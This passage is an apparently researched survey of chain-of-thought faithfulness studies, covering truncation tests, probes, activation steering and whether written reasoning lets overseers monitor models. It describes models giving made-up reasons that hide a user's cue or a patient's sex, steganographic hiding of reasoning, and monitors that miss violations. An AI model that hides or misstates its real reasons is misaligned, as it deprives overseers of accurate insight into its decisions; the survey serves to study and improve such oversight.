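Almost 40% of this chain therefore comes after the answer "settled", although each of those steps was as likely to change the answer as any other. Models do not change their answers at random like this, but the example shows that a long stretch without changes does not establish that the model had stopped deliberating.

Restricting a sample to chains with correct final answers has a similar effect. It removes every chain in which a check missed an error and leaves mostly chains with no error to find. For example, Kang and colleagues cut chains at a candidate answer and let the original model finish, and the model gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases. This supports premise 1, since a model that has just stated an answer will repeat it when stopped. But it provides little evidence about the deleted reflections, because every chain in the sample had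 ended correctly and had stated the right answer more than six times.

The remedy is to choose the steps before knowing their outcome. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They had GPT-5 classify the rechecks of intermediate results in chains from four reasoning models, and found that about 85–95% only confirmed what the model had already worked out. They then stored past rechecks and whether each had found an error. When a model began a new recheck, their system looked up similar cases, and if those had rarely found errors, it inserted a short text telling the model to move on.

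This saved up to 20.3% of the tokens without loss of accuracy. Because the system chose which rechecks to suppress before the model carried them out, this is better evidence that the suppressed text was dispensable than counting confirmations afterwards. But those rechecks may still have been able to catch errors, since a check on a step that almost never goes wrong is dispensable even if it works perfectly. Long and colleagues also deliberately kept the rechecks that past experience suggested were useful.

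To tell whether a check can catch errors, an experimenter also needs chains that contain errors. A good model produces few of these, so planting errors is more direct than looking for natural ones.

### Components that carry out a check

We can also test whether a check is real by looking for the parts of the model that perform it. Lee, Sun and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), using a 3-billion-parameter model they trained by reinforcement learning on CountDown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model tries different combinations, labelling each failure "not 28", until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and writes "this works".

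The researchers looked for the attention heads involved, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model had found a correct solution. With these 33 switched off, the model failed to recognise correct solutions in nearly all of 300 test problems, labelling them wrong and continuing to search. Switching off just three of these heads had almost the same effect.

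The model therefore wrote "this works" after comparing the result with the target. If it had used the words as a stock phrase after any answer it favoured, losing access to the target would have made no difference. In this model, a check that confirmed the answer could have come out differently.

The finding covers a narrow kind of check. The prompt gives the target, so the model only has to compare two numbers, but most problems don't state the result in advance. The model had also found a correct solution to each of the 300 problems, so the experiment shows that the damaged check raises false alarms but doesn't measure how many errors the intact check would catch. In CountDown, each verdict is part of the search for an answer, while the disputed text in longer chains usually comes after the model has found one.

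The researchers repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, after showing it five worked examples of the game. They had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, and the effect was mostly temporary. The model would reject a correct solution, then write "Wait", recalculate and accept it. They take this as a sign that verification in the larger model involves more components than they found. They had disabled the heads only when the model was about to give its verdict, and the recalculation that followed corrected the mistake. Had they left the heads on, the first verdict would have been right and the same recalculation would have changed nothing.

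## Why post-hoc reasoning need not be unfaithful

Suppose the truncation test worked perfectly. The forced answer was the model's real conclusion, it never changed afterwards, and nothing in the remaining text could have changed it. According to premise 4, there is then no reason to expect that text to be faithful. But Lanham and colleagues allowed that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and ordinary explanations show how.

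Someone asked whether 3,735 is prime may see at once that it isn't, because it ends in 5. If they then write "It ends in 5, so 5 divides it", the sentence comes after the conclusion and doesn't affect it, but it gives their actual reason. If they write "3 × 1,245 = 3,735" instead, the proof is valid but isn't how they knew. Both explanations are post-hoc, and deleting either would leave the answer unchanged.

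### Influence, necessity and faithfulness

Reasoning can influence an answer without being necessary for it. Necessity is the stronger condition that the model could not have reached the answer without the text. A model that answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time without reasoning and 90% of the time with it is clearly influenced by its reasoning, but it can often do without. Faithfulness can be present or absent whether or not the text has any influence:

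| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Text influences the answer | Someone multiplies two long numbers on paper and reads off the result. | A manager who favours graduates of one university lists each candidate's merits, follows the list, and never mentions the university. |
| Text does not influence the answer | Someone sees that 3,735 ends in 5 and then writes that down as the reason. | Someone sees that 3,735 ends in 5 and then writes "3 × 1,245 = 3,735" as the reason. |

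The manager's list affects the decision, because the preference for one university shaped what went onto it. Without the list, the manager might choose someone else. The list would therefore appear influential in a truncation test, even though it hides the reason that mattered most.

Premise 4 is partly true. If a model depends on the intermediate results it writes down, a mistake in them will tend to produce a wrong answer, so a correct answer is some evidence that the results are correct and that the model used them. Text that doesn't influence the answer lacks this connection to it, but the two may be connected in another way, as they are for the person who noticed the final 5.

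### Two routes to the same answer

An unchanged answer does not even establish that the text had no influence. An outcome is overdetermined if it has two or more causes and each would have been enough by itself. Suppose a model can work out 17 × 24 internally, and can also get the result from its written steps:

| | Written steps present | Written steps deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal calculation works | 408 | 408 |
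| Internal calculation blocked | 408 | wrong answer |

The truncation test compares only the two cells in the first row. Because they match, the steps appear to have had no effect, but the second row shows that the steps alone could produce the answer. The test can't distinguish whether the model used the steps, a route that bypasses them, or both in the original run.

A hypothetical example shows how much influence the test could miss. Suppose the written reasoning and the internal route each give the right answer 90% of the time, independently of each other, and the model answers correctly whenever at least one of them does. Its accuracy is 99% with the text and 90% without it. Deleting the text therefore turns only 9% of answers from right to wrong, although the text alone would have produced the right answer in 90% of cases. If a better model gets the internal route right 99% of the time,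 that figure falls to 0.9%. The same-answer rate rises even though the written reasoning is as good as before. Real models may not combine the two routes this neatly, but the example is one more reason not to read the higher same-answer rates of larger models as a decline in faithfulness.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, face a similar problem called self-repair. When they disable a component, the output hardly changes because a later component makes up for the loss. As nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they treat this as a complication and do not conclude that the component was deceptive.

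### A single causal path as the standard

The comparison with self-repair is part of a broader argument about what researchers have been measuring. Since they can't see how a large model really reached its answer, nostalgebraist argues, they test something easier, namely whether the answer depends on the written text alone. This amounts to testing for a single causal path:

question → chain of thought → answer

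This path is not necessary for faithfulness. On an easy question, a model may work out the answer internally, and this internal reasoning may then produce both the text and the answer:

chain of thought ← internal reasoning → answer

A post-hoc chain of thought can accurately record reasoning that has already happened. Deleting the text then leaves the answer unchanged because the answer never depended on the text.

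A chain of thought can also be unfaithful even when the answer depends entirely on the text. A model could write an argument for answer A based on reason B, while its choice of words encodes a different argument for A based on reason C. A person reading the text would wrongly conclude that the model relied on B. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text in this way is called steganography.

The single path may not even be desirable. In nostalgebraist's thought experiment, someone has to name the language most people speak in Paris. A machine takes control of their voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then releases them just before the last word. They can either say "French", which is true but contradicts what they have just said, or stay consistent by saying "Italian", which is false. Experimenters who plant mistakes in a model's reasoning would count "French"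 as unfaithful, although it is the honest answer. When a commenter on the post put this scenario to about twenty models, almost all chose "French", but Claude 3 Opus chose "Italian" every time.

The Paris example is an objection to planting mistakes but not to truncation, because a truncated prefix contains only what the model itself wrote. The second diagram is the objection to premise 4. In it, the text and the answer have a common cause, which is a reason to expect the text to be faithful even if it doesn't influence the answer. However, the diagram shows only that post-hoc text can be a transcript, not how often it is one.

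The best reply came from a commenter, Reed, who corrected the post's account of an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023). A model was asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. The sentence is plausible because Rooney was a footballer and "the eighteen" is the penalty area. When the user suggested that it was implausible, the model agreed, and its explanation was that the phrase is uncommon in soccer, with no mention of the user's suggestion.

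nostalgebraist had described the model's reasoning in such cases as roughly constant, with only the answer changing. In fact the model had made up new reasons to fit the suggested answer. nostalgebraist accepted the correction but not the alarm, since people also rationalise without mentioning what moved them, and a model trained on human writing will do the same unless someone asks it not to. That may explain the behaviour, but it doesn't make the explanation accurate. The example is damaging because the question is easy. Easy questions are where we would most expect the text to be a transcript, and here the model wrote a pretext.

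Another commenter, maxnadeau of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed that post-hoc reasoning is acceptable if it accurately explains what the model did. If it doesn't, it can leave out important reasons and lead people to predict wrongly how the model will behave on other inputs. Such predictions can be used to test post-hoc text even if the text influenced nothing. If "It ends in 5" was the real reason for rejecting 3,735, the person should reject 3,745 just as quickly, even though it is not divisible by 3. The model's stated reason about soccer implies that it would have rejected the sentence whatever the user suggested, and that prediction fails.

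### Influence and faithfulness in the same models

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* measures influence and faithfulness separately in eight open models of three types: reasoning models, instruction-tuned models, which had learned to follow instructions from examples and human feedback, and distilled models, smaller ones that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the chains and answers of DeepSeek-R1. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks on commonsense, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. Most of the questions were of kinds where earlier work had found that a chain of thought helps little.

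The researchers measured influence by how often the final answer differed from the forced answer at cut 0, and by how the model's confidence in its final answer (the probability of that option relative to the others) changed over the chain of thought.

| Type of model | Answers changed by the reasoning | Typical confidence in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 65% | rises clearly, often sharply near the end |
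| Instruction-tuned | 25% | flat, except on hard questions such as GPQA |
| Reasoning | 24% | mostly flat for Qwen3-32B, more movement for QwQ-32B |

The distilled models depended far more on their written reasoning, but the instruction-tuned models often matched their final accuracy. The distilled models were also much less certain at the start. A model that guesses among four options before reasoning will change its answer about 75% of the time, so their 65% rate suggests that many of their initial answers were little better than guesses. The researchers interpret the late jumps in confidence as a sign that these models needed the whole chain, but the last step may simply state the answer, which the model then repeats.

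The reasoning models changed their answers as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but when they did, they more often replaced a wrong answer with the right one. QwQ-32B's confidence changed during the reasoning even when its answer stayed the same.

To test faithfulness, the researchers added cues pointing to a randomly chosen option. One was a sentence in which a Stanford professor favours that option, and the other was a block of metadata with the option in an answer field. They kept the cases in which the cue had changed the model's answer to that option. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the model had acknowledged in its reasoning that it used the cue. Merely mentioning the cue did not count. If the model had not acknowledged using it, the researchers classed the chain as unfaithful because it omitted a known cause of the answer.

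They expected the model's confidence in the suggested answer to stay flat through unfaithful chains, because if the cue had already decided the answer, the model should favour it before writing anything. In the reasoning models, confidence was high from the start and stayed there. But it was just as flat in chains where the model acknowledged the cue, such as QwQ-32B's on GPQA. In those chains, the reasoning apparently did little to change the answer, yet the model still reported the cue that had caused it.

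By contrast, in two of the distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, confidence in the suggested answer often rose during unfaithful chains, much as it did in chains that acknowledged the cue. The text moved the model towards an answer but left out the reason for choosing it. A truncation test would have scored these chains well and QwQ-32B's faithful chains poorly.

These results suggest that a chain can influence the answer without being faithful, or be faithful without influencing it, but each measurement is partial. A chain that acknowledges a cue is faithful about that cue, but the rest of its text may still be invented. A flat line may come from an overdetermined answer, which the model could have reached either through the chain or without it. The curves are averages, so a gradual rise could come from chains that each jump at a different step.

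Anthropic ran a similar test on larger models in 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Whether the chains that omitted the hint were unfaithful depends on how much an explanation has to include. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that such tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many components, and a short narrative has to leave most of it out. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

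"Incomplete" is a fair description of a chain of thought that omits one of many small factors, but a poor one if the omitted factor decided the answer, as the cue did in the cases that *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* selected. A reader would then draw the wrong conclusion about what the answer depended on, even if each step was accurate.

### Necessary reasoning that omits a cause

A commenter on the forum post *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* objected to drawing broad conclusions from hint experiments, because a model can follow a hint within a single forward pass (the computation that produces one token) and so does not need to write anything about it. The commenter was more hopeful about reasoning too long to fit in one pass, such as a plan to deceive the developers during training. Several safety researchers had made the more general argument that if a model cannot reach its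 answer without writing out its reasoning, anyone reading that reasoning will be able to see what the model is doing.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that this leaves open what the reasoning is necessary for. A model that diagnoses patients might have to write out conversions of laboratory values, but be able to take account of the patient's age without writing about it. They distinguish four levels of necessity, and each level includes the conditions of the ones before it:

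- **Level 0:** The model may be able to reach the answer without a chain of thought, so the text may be a rationalisation.
- **Level 1:** The model needs the chain of thought to reach the answer, but perhaps not to take account of the particular factor that a monitor is looking for.
- **Level 2:** The factor cannot act separately from the chain of thought. Age might, for example, slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else.
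- **Level 3.m:** The model has to devote at least m forward passes in a row mainly to that factor.

They counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model gave the target answer with a probability under 1% when it had to answer without reasoning. One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from 22 patient attributes, with ten possible conditions. Random guessing would give each condition a probability of 10%, so a value under 1% means that the model leaned firmly towards other diagnoses. The model is therefore very unlikely to have settled on the right diagnosis before writing, although a forced answer can fail to reveal a conclusion it has already reached.

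To measure how much an attribute mattered, Bürger and colleagues deleted it from the patient's description and compared the results over as many as 2,000 sampled chains per version. They calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ the share without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without, then R = 0.1/0.5 = 20%, and the attribute must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. The true share can be higher because of overdetermination. The attribute may also have contributed to diagnoses that the other evidence would have produced anyway.

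A second model then read the chains and judged whether the reasoning actively used each attribute. A mention alone did not count, because models often begin by restating all the information given about the patient. The monitorability score is the share of correct responses whose reasoning uses the attribute, divided by R and capped at 1. In the example above, a model that used the attribute in 2% of its written explanations would score 0.02/0.20 = 0.1.

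Among the correct thyroid diagnoses for which Qwen3-8B needed its chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a record field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. On a second medical task with 48 possible diseases, it also left out the influence of sex and age much more often than was consistent with their measured effects. Post-hoc rationalisation can't explain these omissions if the model did not have the answer before it wrote the text.

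These attributes might still have acted separately from the text. The model could have worked through the laboratory values in writing and then adjusted for the patient's sex in the single forward pass that produced the diagnosis. To check this, Bürger and colleagues used forced answers in an unusual way:

1. They took chains that the model had written without seeing the attribute.
2. They forced an answer at 20 evenly spaced positions and found the convergence point.
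3. They added the attribute to the prompt but kept the model's internal state for the prefix exactly as it had been.
4. They forced the answer again at the convergence point and measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis had changed.

This change is the attribute's direct effect on the early answer. If the attribute acts mainly when the model gives its answer, the direct effect should be about as large as the total effect, p₁ − p₀. It was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore passed through the chain of thought, even though the attribute did not appear there as a reason. This puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

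The experiment does not show how this happened. The patient's sex may have slightly influenced many steps, or it may have influenced the reasoning at one point in the middle of the chain. In the first case, Zaman and Srivastava could reasonably call the omission incompleteness, since no single step depended much on the patient's sex. But an explanation that left it out would still mislead a hospital checking for sex bias.

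The percentages also depend on the choice to count an attribute as a key factor if it raises the probability of the target answer by more than eight points. Bürger and colleagues can estimate how often an attribute mattered across many responses, but not whether it mattered in a given one. The score doesn't penalise false reports, so a model could score perfectly by citing every attribute every time. The models had at most 31 billion parameters, and diagnosing a thyroid condition is only a stand-in for the misbehaviour that worries safety researchers. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work at Level 3.m if m is large enough and training has not pushed the model to hide or garble its reasoning. A long plan to deceive would be more likely to reach that level than a slight bias.

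### Oversight as models need less written reasoning

For someone who oversees a model, whether the forced answer changes is therefore a poor basis for believing or ignoring the text. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the evaluation group METR (2025), suggests that a more practical standard is whether the chain of thought contains enough information to monitor the model, even if it doesn't contain everything that affected the decision. The paper reports experiments suggesting that it might. Post-hoc text can meet this standard. If a model has already decided to cheat on a task and then writes that it is cheating, the overseer can learn about the cheating from the text even though the text didn't affect the decision.

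Giving a monitor the chain of thought can also make oversight worse. Exame describes a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of logs or explained the increase. The monitor may have missed more because it accepted plausible justifications in the reasoning. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

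A model that has to write out a long plan leaves an overseer something to read, so necessity still gives some protection, even with the limits that Bürger and colleagues found. That protection is shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture improve this ability, and it also improves as the base model (the model before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) gets better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

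Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity on the company's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to choosing among 2.1.

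draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity become fine-tuned models that can do more without written reasoning. Since developers pursue lower perplexity to make their models more capable, they will tend to increase this ability even if they don't set out to. As it grows, the same-answer rate at cut 0 should rise, even if the text remains just as accurate. Overseers could then rely less on necessity and would need other evidence that the text matches the model's internal process, for example from experiments that alter the model's activations.

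Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to weaken further as perplexity falls. He proposes that developers agree not to advance their models past a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

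## Tests inside the model: reading and altering the answer before it is written

A forced answer shows only what a model writes when an experimenter interrupts it. The model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token, may encode the answer before the model writes it. To test this, researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from the activations. They also change the activations to see whether the answer changes.

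### How probes work

To build a probe for a yes-or-no task, researchers have the model reason through a few hundred questions and answer them. For each question, they save the activations at a chosen point, such as the last token before the reasoning, and label them with the answer the model eventually gave. A typical probe then learns one weight for each activation:

p(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. They usually report an AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

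A probe can be used without asking the model for an answer, so it avoids both placeholder answers and reasoning that continues in the reply. It also helps to rule out coincidental matches. If a model guessed at cut 0 and its reasoning later reached the same option by chance, its activations at cut 0 would not predict the final answer across many questions.

Probes can track things other than the answer. For instance, Scalena and colleagues trained probes that could estimate how far the answer had formed at a given step.

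### Why a readable answer is not yet a decision

A probe can use any information in the activations that correlates with the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether a number is prime, and the activations record that 3,735 ends in 5. A probe trained on enough examples can learn that numbers ending in 5 are usually not prime. It will then predict the answer correctly even if the model has not yet drawn that conclusion.

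Problem difficulty can mislead in the same way. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probes reached an AUC of 0.84, which David interprets as an early self-assessment. But half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A classifier given only which half each problem came from would have reached about 0.77. The probes also worked within each half, so they detected more than this split, but predicting success is different from predicting which answer the model will give.

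The activations may also contain a leaning that the reasoning later overrides. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo passed activations from just before the recommendation to a second model trained to answer questions about them. Jo examined six runs that ended in "drive", and in five of them the second model still reported "walk". Six runs is a very small sample, and the method is fragile. In a check on activations that included the written recommendation to walk, the second model recovered it in 2 of 16 runs when asked an open question, and in 11 when the question named both options.

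A probe may also pick up the next word instead of the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* trained two probes at the same positions in chains about artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. One predicted the candidate the model was about to mention, and the other its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, the next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it, with the final-answer probe's accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

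This problem does not affect every setting. In Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, a probe that could use all the preceding text read the final answer much more easily than the next mention.

Readings taken late in the reasoning are the least informative, because by then the activations may only reflect what the model has already written. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe did about as well as a text-only baseline, with an AUC of 0.64–0.68 against 0.63. By the end, its AUC had risen to 0.98. The early readings give no sign that this model had committed to an answer in advance, and the late reading can't show that the stated reason existed before the model wrote it.

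*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* recommends comparing a probe's output with the answer the model is currently most likely to give, and testing whether that answer remains the most likely after more text and what happens when someone alters the activations.

### Steering the answer before the reasoning starts

In March 2026, researchers published an experiment that combines probing with altering activations. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, whether an action is socially appropriate, and whether a statement follows from a few premises.

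Probes trained on activations at the last token before the reasoning predicted the models' answers with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks and close to 1 on some. On logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88, depending on the model.

Deleting the text gave a similar picture. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then tested whether the direction found by the probe had any effect on the answer:

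1. They averaged the activations before the reasoning over questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction v in the space of activations.
2. They took questions that the model had answered correctly.
3. While the model wrote its reasoning and answer, they changed its activations x at every token to x + αv, with the sign of α chosen to push towards the wrong answer.
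4. They repeated this with a direction of the same length at right angles to v, to check that the model wasn't merely breaking down.
5. For each answer that flipped, a language model judged whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from it.

Steering flipped answers in over half of cases, by Jo's summary, and for most models and tasks it flipped far more than the control direction did. The researchers had the judge classify 200 of the resulting chains twice, to test its consistency. The first round gave these shares:

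| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements | sound: 2.5% | non-entailment: 20% |
| False statements | confabulation: 23.5% | hallucination: 54% |

In one non-entailment case, a model repeated the premise that limes are the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In a confabulation case, a model defended "telling on people" as appropriate by equating it with whistleblowing. The judge gave the same label in both rounds for 81.5% of the chains, so the shares are approximate.

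The results support the idea that some answers are pre-committed, since steering along a direction measured before the model wrote any reasoning could change its answer. Non-entailment is the strongest evidence that the answer doesn't have to follow from the written reasoning, because that reasoning still pointed to the original answer. Confabulation shows that a model can also produce false reasons for an answer imposed by steering. But more than half of the chains were both false and illogical, which looks more like general damage than like producing reasons to fit a fixed answer. The experiment also doesn't show how often any of this happens without steering.

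The researchers note that they kept adding the vector until the model had finished its answer, so they may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no" at the end. That would produce non-entailment without any early decision. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would show whether this happened, but they leave that to future work. They also doubt that the model stores anything as specific as "my answer is no". The direction for anachronisms seemed to correspond to general concepts such as "impossible", from which the answer follows.

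A model can still change an answer it settled on before reasoning. On questions about anachronisms, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 6% of its answers when the researchers removed its reasoning, but 78% when they replaced it with a similar chain that implied the opposite answer. The models evidently used the text when it contradicted their answers, so an unchanged answer after deletion did not mean that they ignored their reasoning.

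### Reasoning models and tool choices

The same method had little success on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were much less accurate on three of the four tasks. They still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but even there, steering flipped hardly more answers than the control direction did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text. That would be evidence against pre-commitment, but the steering may also have been unsuitable for this model.

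In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, in response to a request. Before the reasoning began, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in both models on two benchmarks. The AUC dropped early in the reasoning and then recovered. The decision read at the start matched the one read at the end more than 80% of the time, so a minority of decisions apparently changed during the reasoning. The researchers left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some of its components, which they say calls for a different technique.

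Steering had a clear effect here. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, with 100 requests in each cell.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music. The steered model's reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two language models judged the changes in the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced tool calls on When2Call, and 53 of those involved invented facts, values or user intentions.

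These results support the idea that the model leans toward a decision early, and that this leaning can shape both the text and the decision. They fit Datta and colleagues' finding that forced answers about tool choice almost never change. But they don't show that the text had no effect on the decision. On When2Call, steering flipped only 18% and 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched off, compared with 49% and 62% with it on. Part of the steering's effect may therefore have come through the text, although a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

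### Probe, forced answer and monitor compared

Boppana and colleagues followed the answer through the whole chain in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the chain they compared three predictions of the final answer:

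- a probe's prediction from the activations so far
- the model's own forced answer
- the judgement of a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the chain so far and could name an option or say "N/A"

A probe that read a single token had an average accuracy of 31.9% over all positions in R1's MMLU chains. An attention probe, which combines the earlier tokens using learned weights, reached 88.0%. The same kind of probe reached only 28.2% when trained on random labels, so it was not computing the answers itself.

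On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues calculated a performativity rate, the difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves, averaged over the chain:

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
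|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the length of the chain is scaled to 1, a rate of 0.417 means roughly that the monitor gained 42 percentage points more accuracy over the chain than the probe did. The rate measures how fast the gap between them closes, so a constant gap does not affect it. If the probe rose from 60% to 90% and the monitor from 30% to 60%, the rate would be zero, even though the monitor was always 30 points behind. R1's low rate on GPQA-Diamond does not hide such a gap, because all three curves started close together. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the benchmarks is much weaker.

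The probe and the forced answers agreed on MMLU, so the early forced answers are unlikely to be mostly artefacts of the prompt. The answer was often available before the reasoning, which supports pre-commitment on these questions. R1's results on GPQA-Diamond count against pre-commitment there and suggest that the reasoning text helped produce the answer.

Smaller models again needed more of their reasoning. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU fell from 88.0% for the full R1 to 73.4% for its 32-billion-parameter distilled version and 55.4% for the 1.5-billion version. In the 14- and 32-billion versions, the forced answer became less accurate in the second half of the chain, while the probe did not. A forced answer can therefore fail to show a conclusion that the activations already contain.

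### Changes of direction in the text

If a model is sure of its answer throughout, phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" might not reflect real doubt. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark turns in R1's reasoning on MMLU questions, meaning steps where it backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. These chains had 0.020 turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS had more turns overall but a similar contrast, with 0.053 per step in the confident chains and 0.096 in the others.

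Turns are therefore about half as common when the model is confident, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. This twofold difference does not support the abstract's stronger claim that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Even in the confident chains, about one step in 50 was a turn. Such a turn could be inert or a real check that found nothing wrong.

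The researchers also tested whether turns within each chain tended to fall within ten steps of a shift of at least 20% in the probe's confidence. In R1's MMLU chains, reconsiderations were twice as likely after a shift, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the turn sometimes seemed to come before the shift. The results changed substantially with the window size and the threshold, so a "Wait" isn't a reliable sign that the model is changing its mind at that moment.

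One question asked R1 what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% as soon as the question ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

The other question asked what the command `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, given a tuple (a list of fixed values) that starts with "abcd". In Python 2 the command prints "abcd", but Python 3 requires parentheses. The probe's leading prediction was option B, the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At step 38, R1's text pointed out the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to option C.

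Just before step 38, the Python chain would also have looked performative, because the probe already predicted an answer with high confidence while the model was still writing. The text that followed corrected that answer. The "New World Order" chain counts as performative partly because we know that nothing in it changed the probe's reading. Its repeated reviews of the options may have had no effect, but the probe can't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

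### What the gap between probe and monitor measures

The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself, not to treat discussion of an option as support for it, and to output "N/A" rather than guess too early. If a model reviews four options neutrally while its activations already favour B, the probe will predict B and the monitor will output "N/A". The gap therefore measures how long the model favours an answer without indicating it in the text, not whether the reasons in the text are false.

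Boppana and colleagues say that by "performative" they don't mean deceptive, and that if only accuracy counts, it can be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident. Similarly, a doctor who is 95% sure of a diagnosis may still talk through the alternatives before naming it. The doctor hasn't made anything up, even though a listener can't yet tell which diagnosis the doctor favours.

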